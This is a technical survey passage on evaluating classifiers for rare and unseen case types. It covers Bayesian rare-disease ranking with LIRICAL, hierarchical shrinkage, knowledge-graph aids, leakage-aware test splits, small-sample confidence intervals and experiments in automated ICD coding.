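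$$\frac{P(D\mid h_1,\dots,h_n)}{P(\text{not }D\mid h_1,\dots,h_n)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(h_i\mid D)}{P(h_i\mid \text{not }D)}$$

LIRICAL takes the frequencies from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) annotations. If a published study found the abnormality in 7 of 10 patients with the disease, the probability is 0.7. For patients without the disease, LIRICAL uses the abnormality's average frequency across all diseases in the database (7,623 in the 2019 version). The method needs no training cases from hospitals, so it handles an unseen disease the same way as any other.

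The same arithmetic can compare two diseases directly. Suppose a common disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and a rare one affects 1 in 100,000, and a patient has three findings:

| Finding | Probability in the rare disease | Probability in the common disease | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |

The ratios multiply to 1,008. The prior odds of the rare disease versus the common one are 1 to 100, so the rare disease comes out about 10 times as likely.

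Now suppose that the graph wrongly gives finding C a probability of 0.01 in the rare disease instead of 0.7, but the other five probabilities are correct. For the same patient, the third ratio drops from 7 to 0.1 and the product to 14.4. Multiplying by the prior odds then makes the common disease about 7 times as likely as the rare one.

A gap in the graph does less damage if the system treats it as unknown. Leaving out finding C gives a product of 144, and the rare disease stays ahead by 1.4 to 1. LIRICAL's documentation describes a harsher rule, under which a finding unrelated to anything in the disease's entry gets a ratio of 1/100, strong evidence against the disease. This makes sense if the entry is complete, but it penalises a disease whose entry is incomplete.

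When an entry lists a finding without a frequency, LIRICAL uses a frequency of 100%, which can instead overestimate how common the finding is. For example, 19 of 437 people (about 4%) with neurofibromatosis type 1 had seizures. Without that count in the annotation, LIRICAL would have used a probability 23 times too high.

The multiplication also assumes that findings are independent within each disease. Suppose that B and C always occur together in the common disease, so 10% of its patients have both. All three findings then occur in 0.5% of its patients, ten times as many as the multiplication gives, and the rare disease no longer ranks ahead of the common one. The table lists each finding's frequency separately, so it doesn't show this dependence. Mazzetto and colleagues' example isolates this problem.

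By default, LIRICAL gives every disease the same prior. In the example, this would put the rare disease ahead by 1,008 to 1, or by 14 to 1 with the wrong entry. Robinson and colleagues defend equal priors for genome-sequencing projects, where they suspect that rarer diseases come up more often than common, easily recognised ones. They suggest using Orphanet's prevalence figures as priors in general care.

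A clinician often suspects a group of diseases before any test. *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the user raise the prior probability of every disease in a branch of Mondo, a disease hierarchy. This improved the average rank of the right diagnosis on 787 published cases, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose branches related to that diagnosis. They warn that choosing the wrong branch can lower the rank of the right diagnosis. The method also failed in a few cases where software could not match a disease to its place in Mondo.

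### Borrowing from parents and siblings

A hierarchy can also help a model estimate what a rare type looks like. *Improving Classification When a Class Hierarchy is Available Using a Hierarchy-Based Prior* describes a model in which each type's weights are the sum of terms along its branch. Siblings share their parent's term, which the model can learn from all their cases, so the rare type's few cases only have to determine how its weights differ from the parent's.

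The statistical principle is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate based on little data towards a group average:

$$\text{estimate} = w\,\bar{x} + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average over the type's own $n$ cases and $\mu$ is the family average. The variance $\sigma_0^2$ measures how much types in the family differ, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much cases of one type differ. If $\sigma^2$ is ten times $\sigma_0^2$, then $w = n/(n+10)$. The weight on a billing code's own average is then 99% for a code with 1,000 notes and one sixth for a code with two. A code with no notes gets the family average.

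*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that shrinkage lowers the mean squared error. For the code with two notes, the error is a sixth of what it would be without shrinkage. But this is an average over types, and the error can rise for a type that differs a lot from its family.

The family average may mostly reflect the most common case type in the family. As *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) explains, groups with weak data move most towards the common mean and count least in setting it. Suppose a family contains only theft, with 10,000 cases, and robbery, with two. With the same variances as before, theft gets about 86% of the weight in the family average. The final estimate for robbery then gives five-sevenths of the weight to the theft data and two-sevenths to the robbery data.

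If 2% of the thefts and both of the robberies involve violence, the model will estimate that only about 30% of robberies do. Violence should favour robbery over theft by 50 to 1, but the hierarchy reduces this to 15 to 1, weakening the feature that separates the two charges.

Huggins and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners*, worked out when borrowing should help. For a type with many cases and a related one with two, the hierarchical model has the better guarantee if

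$$4\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2 \le \lVert\theta_1\rVert^2 + \lVert\theta_2\rVert^2 + C s^2 d$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights that best identify each type, $d$ is the number of features, $s^2$ is the variance of the prior and $C$ is a constant below 0.863. Roughly, the two types must need similar weights. The result compares upper limits on the loss, so it doesn't prove that the model will do better in a given case.

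They use it to explain an earlier image experiment with 200 kinds of object. Grouping similar-looking objects improved accuracy on most of them, but lowered it on "umbrella" and "merchandise", which look unlike the others. A simpler model that pulled all the objects towards a single average produced smaller gains and, almost always, smaller losses.

*GRAM* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) lets a neural network learn how much of each medical code's representation should come from its ancestors in a hierarchy. When the network learned to predict heart failure, a rare code for a collapsed lung took most of its representation from its highest ancestor, while the very common code for high blood pressure relied mainly on its own. In predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from intensive care data, the network included the right diagnosis among its top 20 guesses 17.9% of the time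 for the second-rarest fifth of diagnosis groups, compared with 7.3% for the same kind of network without the hierarchy. For the most common fifth, the figures were 62.7% and 62.4%.

It is hard to determine how much of this gain comes from the hierarchy. Replacing every code with its parent reached 13.3%, and GRAM reached only 10.2% when it was not initialised from data on which codes and ancestors occur together. GRAM also used the hierarchy to represent the patient's past codes, while the frequency bands group the diagnoses to be predicted, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about recognising rare types.

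### A test with an incomplete graph

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving rare disease classification using imperfect knowledge graph*, tested whether a classifier could use a general-purpose knowledge graph to choose which words to focus on. Their main dataset had 51,374 symptom descriptions that patients had posted on a Chinese consultation website, covering 805 diseases. Each disease in the rarest band had at most ten descriptions.

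The classifier counted words. If a word also appeared in the graph's entries for the diseases, the researchers added it to the input a second time, which gave it more weight. For syringomyelia, a disease of the spinal cord with 12 training descriptions, this raised the weight of "temperature sensation" from 0.52 to 0.82. For comparison, the researchers picked words for extra weight using only statistics from the training data.

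The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses cases of a disease or assigns it to the wrong cases. Each figure is an average over the diseases in the row.

| Disease's share of descriptions | Diseases | No extra weight | Words picked from training data | Words picked from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.02% | 89 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 36.9 |
| 0.02–0.05% | 277 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 43.1 |
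| 0.05–0.1% | 205 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| 0.1–0.5% | 194 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| 0.5–1% | 32 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 61.9 |

The graph clearly beat the training-data statistics only for the rarest diseases. In the next-rarest band, picking words without the graph gave about two thirds of the gain. The second dataset had only ten diseases below 0.1%, too few to support firm conclusions.

The graph had entries for 751 of the 805 diseases. For the other 54, the software chose the entry that shared the most words with the disease's descriptions, so complex congenital heart disease got the entry for antiarrhythmics, a class of drugs. Adding these substitutes raised the score in the rarest band by less than 0.1 points and lowered it in the next two by about half a point each. Li and colleagues conclude that a graph doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Their results support this for a graph with a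 few gaps, but filling the gaps with loosely related entries hardly helped.

### Four predictions

If structure helps for the reasons given here, its gains should be concentrated in rare types. In the shrinkage example, borrowing removes 83% of the squared error for a type with two cases and 1% for a type with 1,000. The results of Li and colleagues and of Choi and colleagues broadly fit this pattern. If a method improves common and rare types equally, the gain probably comes from something else, such as extra text or a larger model.

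Gains should also shrink as models store more of the graph's facts from training. Li and colleagues' classifier started with no medical knowledge, so almost any entry could add information. A current language model's training data probably included most of what a public graph contains, and repeating a fact that the model already uses adds nothing. Multiplying the graph's ratios into the model's probabilities could even count the same evidence twice. But Calderon and colleagues found that strong models fail to recall many of the facts they have stored, so a graph could still help by putting the right fact in the prompt. The gain should be largest for small models and for facts that a model can't recall unaided.

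If the gain comes from the graph's facts, scrambling the graph should remove it. Giving the rare disease in the worked example the frequencies of an unrelated disease would usually put it far behind. A scrambled hierarchy, however, could keep part of the gain. In the image experiment that Huggins and Tenenbaum analysed, pulling every object towards one overall average already helped with most objects, and a scrambled hierarchy does something similar. The contribution of the real families is therefore the difference in gain between the real and scrambled hierarchies.

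Finally, a structured prior should fail where the graph also has little information about the rare types. This may happen often, because curators have few published cases to work from when a disease has few patients. For example, the HPO entry for Meckel syndrome type 7 records a heart-vessel defect in two of seven patients, so the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 71%.

An average over all rare types can hide such failures, so a good test would sort the types by how complete their entries are as well as by how many cases they have. Filling in the entries should raise scores without any change to the method. *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* reports that LIRICAL matched patients to diseases better after curators expanded the entries.

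## How test splits isolate rare and unseen types

Developers usually test a model on a random sample of their labelled cases and train it on the rest. This test set often contains no cases of a rare type. If 10% of the cases go into the test set, a type with two cases has a 19% chance of appearing there, and a type with ten cases has a 65% chance. The test set therefore includes many frequent types but only a few rare ones, selected by chance.

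Averaging the results over cases then hides the few rare ones that did get in. Suppose a test set has 100 cases: 90 of type A, 8 of type B and 2 of type C. A model gets every A and B case right and labels both C cases B. Each case has one label, so micro-F1 is the same as accuracy, 0.98. Macro-F1 starts from a separate score for each type:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of the type's cases that the model found, $FN$ the number it missed, and $FP$ the number of other cases it wrongly assigned to the type.

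| Type | Cases | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.89 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |

The mean of the three scores is about 0.63, which suggests a problem but doesn't show where it is, since a model that did moderately badly on all three types could have the same mean. Macro-F1 also depends on how a study treats types with no test cases, which led to a correction in medical coding.

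A small set of real patients shows the same effect. Cara, Zaripova and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Sparsification for GNN-based Rare Disease Diagnosis*, tested PhenoApt, a tool that uses a patient's symptoms to rank the genes that might be responsible. A few common genes accounted for around three quarters of the 146 patients. PhenoApt's mean reciprocal rank was 0.505 overall, but it was 0.64 for patients with the common genes and 0.093 for the others.

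### Frequency bands and few-shot label sets

The easiest remedy is to keep the random split and report separate scores for bands of types with similar numbers of training cases. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) also balanced the sample, with 50 discharge summaries from each of three bands. The bands are based on how often a summary's rarest code occurs in the training data (up to 100 times, 101 to 1,000 times, or more than 1,000 times).

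Even summaries in the rarest band contain mostly common codes, so scoring whole summaries would again mostly measure performance on those. The study therefore sorted individual codes into bands. Each missed or wrongly added code counts as an error in its own band. In the example above, both misses would count against C's band and both false alarms against B's.

Bands only sort the results, so they can't show how a model handles a type that is new to it. They also cover only the types the dataset's builders kept. *Bridging the Version Gap* (2026) notes that a standard medical coding benchmark includes only codes with at least ten occurrences. Restoring the others raised the number of ICD-10 codes from about 8,000 to 26,000, so the benchmark's bands leave out more than two thirds of the codes in the records.

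Many coding studies add a group of unseen codes. In *A Pseudo Label-wise Attention Network for Automatic ICD Coding* (2021), "seen" codes have more than five training cases, "few-shot" codes have one to five, and "zero-shot" codes have none but occur in the validation or test data. The paper's model placed 55.3% of the correct zero-shot codes among its top ten predictions.

How good that result is depends on which codes are candidates for the ten places. Ranking an unseen code against other unseen codes is much easier than ranking it against the whole catalogue, as Palatucci and colleagues found when they added the training words to the candidates in their brain-scan experiment. In the harder setting, called generalised zero-shot, the model has to handle seen and unseen codes together. *Generalized Zero-shot ICD Coding* (2019) raised F1 on the unseen codes in that setting from near zero to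 20.91%.

Codes in such a zero-shot group are unseen only because all their cases happened to fall outside the training set, and closely related codes usually remain in it. *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?* used 16 zero-shot codes from MIMIC-IV. The researchers made artificial summaries for them by finding existing summaries with a sibling code and swapping in the unseen one. A model can also use sibling codes, so a good score on the zero-shot codes may not carry over to a code from an unfamiliar part of the catalogue.

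### Holding out whole types

Researchers can instead choose some types and remove all their cases from the training data. This works even for frequent types, which provide plenty of test cases. But a frequent type probably has a much fuller entry in the graph than a rare one, so a method that relies on the graph may do better on this test than it would on types that are actually rare.

Cara and colleagues measured how much the split matters for their model, RareNet, which searches the part of a knowledge graph around a patient's symptoms for the responsible gene. They used about 42,000 simulated patients. When no test patient shared a responsible gene with a training patient, RareNet ranked the right gene first for 27.2% of test patients, compared with 57.4% on a random split of the same patients.

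Two other tools scored almost the same on both splits: Shepherd went from 13.0% to 13.1% and PhenoApt from 8.8% to 9.0%. Cara and colleagues suggest this is because both tools' developers had pretrained them on the full graph, which included every gene. A simpler explanation is that the team used Shepherd's published weights and PhenoApt's online service, so moving patients between the training and test sets probably didn't change either tool. Under either explanation, the genes were unseen for RareNet but not necessarily for the tools it was compared with.

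### Splits by template and by combination

A model can do well on familiar types by matching wording, and text-to-SQL researchers developed a split to detect this. Text-to-SQL systems translate English questions into SQL, the standard query language for databases. "Which states border Texas?" and "Which states border Massachusetts?" need the same query with one name changed. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* that the usual split by question puts the same query in both the training and test sets. They replaced names and values with blanks and assigned each resulting template, with all its questions, to only one set.

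They also built a simple baseline that picks a template from the training data and fills in the blanks. It can't produce a new query, so it must score zero on the template split. On the usual split, it scored 80% on a set of students' questions about courses and 95% on a set about restaurants. Those figures show how much of a benchmark score can come from recognising templates. A stronger neural model scored 70% on the course questions with the usual split and 0% with the template split. On questions about flights, it fell from 51% to 32%.

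The 2018 split still allowed near-copies, because two templates could differ only in the name of a table or column. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) blanks out those names too. Applying the idea to law or medicine is harder, because a program can derive the template of an SQL query, but a person has to decide when two case reports share a fact pattern. For the dormitory thefts described earlier, all reports of someone entering a dormitory and taking phones would have to go on the same side of the split.

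Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond I.I.D*, separated new combinations from new ingredients. Their dataset, GrailQA, has 64,331 questions about Freebase, a large general knowledge graph. Each question comes with a formal query built from schema items, which are the graph's relations and classes plus functions such as counting. If $S_q$ is the set of items in a question's query and $S_{\text{train}}$ the set of all items in the training queries, the three levels are:

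- i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"): $S_q \subseteq S_{\text{train}}$, and the question comes from the same distribution as the training questions.
- Compositional: $S_q \subseteq S_{\text{train}}$, but no training question has the same query.
- Zero-shot: at least one item in $S_q$ is not in $S_{\text{train}}$.

Half of the test questions are zero-shot and come from ten subject areas that are missing from the training data. The other two levels each make up a quarter of the questions. The definitions of these levels don't cover the names of particular people and places, so the same names can appear in both the training and test data.

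An unseen disease is often a compositional problem because patients with common diseases have shown each of its findings, but not all of them together. This is when an attribute table can help.

A method's measured benefit can depend on the level tested. Gu and colleagues ran one model with GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, and with BERT, a pretrained language model that takes the surrounding words into account. BERT raised F1 from 51.6 to 53.9 on i.i.d. questions, from 18.5 to 36.0 on compositional questions, and from 3.1 to 29.3 on zero-shot questions. For a question about the Oakland Raiders' home games, the GloVe version chose a relation about sports stadiums that it had seen in training, while the BERT version found the right relation in American football, an area it had never trained on.

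### Splits by path length and by time

Answering some questions requires following several links in a graph. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a reasoning path as a sequence of triples in which each one starts where the previous one ended. A path might lead from a symptom to a disease, then to a gene, and then to a drug. A split by path length trains a model on short paths and tests it on longer ones.

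A split that holds out long paths tests whether the model can chain facts, not whether it can handle a new type, because every link in a long path can be familiar. Longer questions are harder regardless of the split, so a fair comparison needs a second model trained on long paths to show how much of the performance drop comes from not having seen them. Long paths can also be scarce. In GrailQA, 44,340 questions use one relation and only 127 use four.

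A split by time puts older cases in the training set and newer ones in the test set, since a system installed in a hospital also handles cases newer than its training data. This produces unseen types naturally, because catalogues change. *Automated Clinical Coding* (2022) lists new codes with few or no training cases among the problems caused by changes in terminology. But the new types need their own score, because most patients in the later period have the same common conditions as before. The average score mostly reflects those conditions, and a drop in it could come from new note-writing habits instead of new types.

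### Test sets balanced across types

Researchers can also build a test set with the same number of cases of each type. Plain accuracy then weights all types equally, and the set has enough cases of rare types to measure performance on them. This design doesn't remove anything from training, so it can be combined with any of the others.

Balancing a test set also makes false alarms look rarer than they are in real use. Suppose a type makes up 1 in 1,000 real cases, and a model flags 90% of those cases but also 1% of all others. In a test set with 100 cases of the type and 100 others, the model flags 90 correctly and one wrongly, so about 99% of its flags are right. Among 100,000 real cases, it flags 90 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about 8% of the flags a coder would review are right.

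### Related types on opposite sides of a split

Holding out a type does not remove related types from the training set, and their cases can supply much of what the model needs to recognize the held-out type. Suppose diseases X and Y both result from faults in gene G, and the graph links each of them to G. Patients with either disease tend to have weak muscles and a curved spine. If X is in the training set and Y is only in the test set, the model learns from X's patients to connect these findings with G. When it gets a patient with Y, it can follow the same findings to G and from there to Y.

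A third disease, Z, shares a second gene, H, with Y. X and Z share no gene, but each shares one with Y, so all three have to go on the same side of the split. Such a group is a connected component of the graph, and a group-disjoint split puts each whole component on one side. The rare-disease benchmark *GraphRareBench* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits its diseases this way.

Relatedness is usually a matter of degree. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, measure the leakage of a split by adding up the similarity of all pairs that the split separates:

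$$L = \sum_{\substack{\text{pairs } x,\,x' \text{ in}\\ \text{different sets}}} \text{sim}(x,x') \cdot \text{size}(x) \cdot \text{size}(x')$$

Each $x$ can be a single item or a cluster, and size is the number of items in it. For example, two families might each contain two diseases, with similarity 0.8 within a family and 0.1 between families. If one whole family goes in the training set and the other in the test set, the similarities between training and test diseases add up to $4 \times 0.1 = 0.4$. If each family is split between the two sets, they add up to $2 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.1 = 1.8$.

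Joeres and colleagues proved that finding the split with the lowest leakage is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly for large datasets. Their software groups similar items into a fixed number of clusters and then distributes the clusters among the sets. On molecule datasets, scores generally fell further below those from a random split when leakage was lower. When each example is a pair, such as a drug and a protein, the software has to discard examples whose two halves end up in different sets.

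Clean splits aren't always possible. If researchers count every kind of link, most of the graph can merge into a single component, leaving little or nothing for the other side of the split. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) describes an earlier drug study whose researchers had to delete links and nodes for this reason before they could split the graph. Many studies separate only one kind of related item. *GLaDiGAtor* (2026), which predicts links between genes and diseases, keeps similar proteins on the same side of the split but leaves the links between diseases available during training.

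How strict a split should be depends on the intended use. If a clinic expects new diseases to have well-studied relatives, a test that keeps those relatives in the training data is fair. *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* makes the same point for drug research, where the substances of interest sometimes come from the same pool as the training data, and recommends testing at several levels of dissimilarity.

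Some leakage occurs because the same people write the test cases and the knowledge base. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) examined a collection of patient records whose curators had also written much of the knowledge base that the diagnosis system searched. The curators may have described the patients in the same terms as the diseases, and splitting the records differently would not fix that. The researchers therefore reran the system on 243 cases of very rare diseases, many of them from groups in Germany and Canada with no connection to those curators.

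### A study of leakage in biomedical link prediction

Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*, measured how much different kinds of leakage inflate link prediction scores. In link prediction, researchers hide some of a graph's links and have a model rank the entities that could complete each one, such as the diseases a given drug might treat. The team tested ten models on three biomedical graphs. Unless noted, the figures below are for ShepherdKG, a graph for rare-disease diagnosis with over 5 million links.

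Brière and colleagues first looked at redundant links. If "disease X resembles disease Y" is in the training data, a model can get "Y resembles X" right in the test data just by reversing the link. *VitaGraph* (2025) had found this in another biomedical graph, with a leakage ratio between training and test data of 65.5% for protein interactions and 18.7% for drug repurposing. When Brière and colleagues removed such duplicates, the MRR of the ComplEx model fell from 0.46 to 0.30. On links between diseases, some models fell from as much as 0.6 to below 0.1, so nearly all their apparent skill came from the duplicates. The overall scores of three graph neural networks, which compute an entity's vector from its neighbours, hardly changed.

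A second experiment tested whether models just favour drugs and diseases with many links. The team scrambled the treatment links but kept the number of links for each drug and disease. The score of RESCAL, the best model on the real treatment links, fell from 0.27 to 0.02, so it had learned more than which drugs and diseases have many links. But on the BioKG graph, one graph neural network scored 0.54 with the real links and 0.50 with the scrambled ones. It predicted false treatments almost as well as true ones, presumably from some pattern that survived the scrambling, so its 0.54 is poor evidence of medical knowledge.

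The third experiment compared ways of choosing the test links. In the "cold-start" splits, the drug or the disease had no treatment links in the training data, though it kept its other links. An independent test set contained 829 pairs of a drug and a rare disease it treats, taken from Orphanet. The table gives RESCAL's results.

| Test links | MRR |
|---|---|
| Random sample of treatment links | 0.27 |
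| Drugs with no treatment links in training | 0.16 |
| Diseases with no treatment links in training | 0.09 |
| Orphanet's rare-disease pairs | 0.016 |

On the random sample, RESCAL ranked the right answer in its top ten 46% of the time, compared with 3.1% on the Orphanet pairs. Training on either cold-start split did not improve the Orphanet result. Holding out whole diseases gave a more realistic estimate than the random split, but it was still more than five times too high.

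The number of training links explains part of the gap. All the models did better on test links whose drug or disease had more than ten treatment links in training, and drugs in the Orphanet set had a median of 529 links of any kind, compared with 1,196 for drugs in the random sample. The Orphanet pairs may also be unusually hard. ShepherdKG originally contained only 164 of the 829 pairs, which the team removed before training, so the graph's builders had missed or left out most of them. Brière and colleagues recommend time splits and independently curated test sets.

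The study covers drugs and treatments, not diagnosis, and most of its models learn from the graph alone, with no pretraining on text. Its findings about test sets are therefore more likely to apply to diagnosis than its scores are.

### What a language model has already read

All these splits control the labelled cases and, at best, the graph, but not what a language model was pretrained on. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* acknowledges that its frequency bands come from MIMIC-IV and that it didn't measure how often the language models had encountered each code elsewhere.

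*GAPD* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares a small language model fine-tuned on the GrailQA training questions with larger models that were given instructions and a few tools but were not fine-tuned on the dataset. The table gives F1 at each level.

| Model | Fine-tuned on GrailQA | i.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' model | Yes | 93.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 |
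| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | No | 68.6 | 68.8 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | No | 64.3 | 65.6 | 79.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 70.1 | 65.7 | 78.0 |

The models without fine-tuning did best on the "zero-shot" questions. The label has no meaning for them, since all three levels are equally new or equally familiar, so these questions seem to be easier. The fine-tuned model generalised less well than it appears to from its scores alone. It scored only 5 points lower on zero-shot questions than on i.i.d. ones, but its lead over Claude shrank from 25 points to 7, so most of what it gained from fine-tuning applied to familiar items.

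A similar check would work for rare diseases or charges. Researchers can run the language model on the same test cases before fine-tuning it, with and without the graph, and report the change for each band. They can also test on types that were added to the catalogue after the model's pretraining data ended, although a new code often describes an old disease.

Seeing material in training doesn't guarantee that a model can use it well. *CompoST* (2025) tested whether language models can interpret new combinations of familiar parts in questions about DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia that the models had probably seen in pretraining. The models scored poorly even with examples in the prompt. A new combination of familiar findings may therefore still be a fair test for a model that has read about each finding.

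### Scores from two or three cases

A rare type has few test cases as well as few training cases. If a model gets one of a type's two test cases right, its estimated accuracy on that type is 50%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 99%. Getting three out of three right gives an interval from 29% to 100%.

This noise also affects macro-F1, because a type with two cases counts as much as a type with 90. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the model had labelled one of the two C cases correctly. C's F1 would rise from 0 to 0.67 and B's from 0.89 to 0.94, so macro-F1 would rise from 0.63 to 0.87, while micro-F1 would rise only from 0.98 to 0.99. A reader who saw only the macro-F1 scores might think the second model was far better, although the two models differ on only one patient.

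Pooling the cases of many rare types helps. For a share $p$ of $n$ cases, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 60% on 50 cases has a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 74%. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes nearly 400 cases. *LatentDx* (2026) has 401 test cases, but they are spread over 235 diseases, an average of fewer than two each, even though it dropped every disease with fewer than ten cases. Its overall score is fairly precise, but a score for any one disease would be nearly useless.

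Scores are least reliable for unseen types. Suppose each of the 16 zero-shot codes in *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?* had one test note. A method that got four right would score 25%, with an interval from 7% to 52%, and one that got six right would score 38%, with an interval from 15% to 65%. That difference couldn't show that the second method was better. Brière and colleagues had a similar problem with Hetionet, the third graph in their study. Its test set had only 76 treatment links, and they warned that the scores might not be reliable.

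Bootstrapping estimates a score's uncertainty by drawing new test sets at random, with repeats, from the existing cases and recomputing the score each time. When a study compares two methods on the same cases, it can resample the difference between their scores, which usually gives a narrower interval because hard cases are hard for both. If several cases belong to one type, the researchers should draw whole types instead of single cases. A model's results on ten patients with the same disease tend to be right or wrong together, so they give much less evidence about the next unseen disease than results on ten patients with different diseases.

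## Comparative experiments in medical coding

Medical coding is the largest test bed for methods that target rare case types. CAIL2018 has more cases but far fewer case types. The notes in MIMIC-IV have nearly two million code assignments. Each note needs many codes, and each code has to be the most specific one that fits.

The catalogue also has a built-in hierarchy, in which neighbouring codes are usually similar, but codes for related conditions can be far apart. For example, anthrax sepsis is A22.7, while sepsis after a medical procedure is T81.44, in another chapter. Human coders therefore also use an alphabetical index that maps clinical terms to codes, and 115 pages of official guidelines, as Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Code Like Humans*.

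### A replication and a corrected score

Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, retrained the leading coding models under identical conditions. Several performed better than earlier papers had reported, because those papers had used poor settings and badly sampled test sets. A new model could therefore beat an old one partly because its developers had tuned only the new one. The replication confirmed that every model struggles with rare codes. Note length, often blamed for errors, had little effect.

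It also corrected the calculation of macro-F1, the average that counts every code equally. The older calculation gave a zero to codes that had no notes in the test set. On the usual MIMIC-III split, only 4,075 of 8,921 codes appear in the test set, so even a perfect model would have scored 46%. Averaging over only the codes in the test set roughly doubled the scores.

Many later papers still use the old calculation, so the same model can have very different reported scores. The usual baseline is PLM-ICD, a language model pretrained on medical text, with one learned vector per code and no added knowledge. HyperAI's leaderboard *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 9* lists the replication's macro-F1 for PLM-ICD as 29.8%. Chen and colleagues report 14.4% on the ICD-9 notes of the same database. The two micro-F1 scores are almost identical, at 62.6% and 62.5%. Part of the difference in macro-F1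 arises because the replication dropped codes with fewer than ten occurrences.

The replication also found that a code's F1 rises with the logarithm of its number of training notes, so going from one note to ten helps about as much as going from ten to 100. Above about 100 notes, F1 levels off. Many papers report results only for the 50 most common codes, which all have more notes than that. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2024) call this practice an oversimplification in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*.

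Scores level off less clearly in other data. Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026), in *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*, used the records of 1.8 million Danish patients. Codes with fewer than 100 training examples did much worse than the rest, but scores kept rising well above 100 examples, and codes with over 10,000 generally averaged above 60%. A hundred notes is probably the level below which models do badly, rather than the level at which more notes stop helping.

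### The code hierarchy

JointLAAT, an early model that uses the code hierarchy, predicts a note's broad categories as well as its full codes, and training minimises the sum of the two errors. Each category pools the notes of all its codes, so the model has more examples to learn from. Its predecessor, LAAT, is nearly the same model without the categories, so comparing the two is a fairly clean test of the hierarchy. In the results that Chen and colleagues collected, the hierarchy raised macro-F1 from 9.9% to 10.7% on MIMIC-III, from 13.1% to 14.2% on MIMIC-IV's ICD-9 notes and from 4.5% to 5.7% on its ICD-10 notes. Micro-F1 rose by at most half a point, so the gain was mainly on less common codes.

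The Danish records show why the gain is limited. With a million training patients, macro-F1 was 43.6% for disease categories and 10.1% at the most detailed level, which has ten times as many codes. Predicting the category correctly narrows the choice, but the model still has to choose among the codes within it, and knowing the category doesn't help distinguish them.

*Towards Semi-Structured Automatic ICD Coding via Tree-based Contrastive Learning* (2023) used the hierarchy in pretraining instead. The model learned to represent sections of notes as similar if their codes were close together in the tree, and the researchers also hid some sections during training. On a set of 50 rare codes, this raised the macro-F1 of a plain network from 11.2% to 22.8% and that of JointLAAT from 20.2% to 28.6%, so the plain network with the new training beat JointLAAT without it. These figures combine the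 effect of the hierarchy with that of hiding sections, a form of data augmentation that needs no hierarchy.

A hierarchy can also be learned from the meanings of codes. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, to output "semantic IDs", short token sequences that stand for the codes, instead of the codes themselves. On MIMIC-IV, macro-F1 rose from 10.7% to 12.0% and micro-F1 from 57.1% to 58.9%. Common codes dominate micro-F1, so performance on them must have improved too.

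### Descriptions and synonyms

A plain classifier learns about a code only from its training notes. The code's name and synonyms are another source of information, available for every code. MSMN, a 2022 model, uses each synonym as a separate query to search the note. On the ICD-10 notes, it scored only slightly higher than PLM-ICD on macro-F1 (5.4% against 4.9%), but its macro-AUC was 97.1%, against 91.9% for PLM-ICD. AUC is the chance that a note with the code scores higher than a note without it. Unlike F1, it doesn't depend on the threshold at which the model assigns a code.

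Synonyms therefore seem to help a model recognise codes much more than the F1 scores suggest. But an AUC of 97.1% is less impressive for a rare code than it sounds. If a code applies to only one of the 7,851 test notes, about 230 other notes will, on average, score higher for that code than the correct note.

Chen and colleagues point out that synonyms often just repeat the name of the condition. For example, a medical thesaurus lists "disorder of urea cycle metabolism, unspecified" as a synonym for "urea cycle disorder". They had GPT-4o write longer descriptions that include causes and complications.

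### Letting common codes inform rare ones

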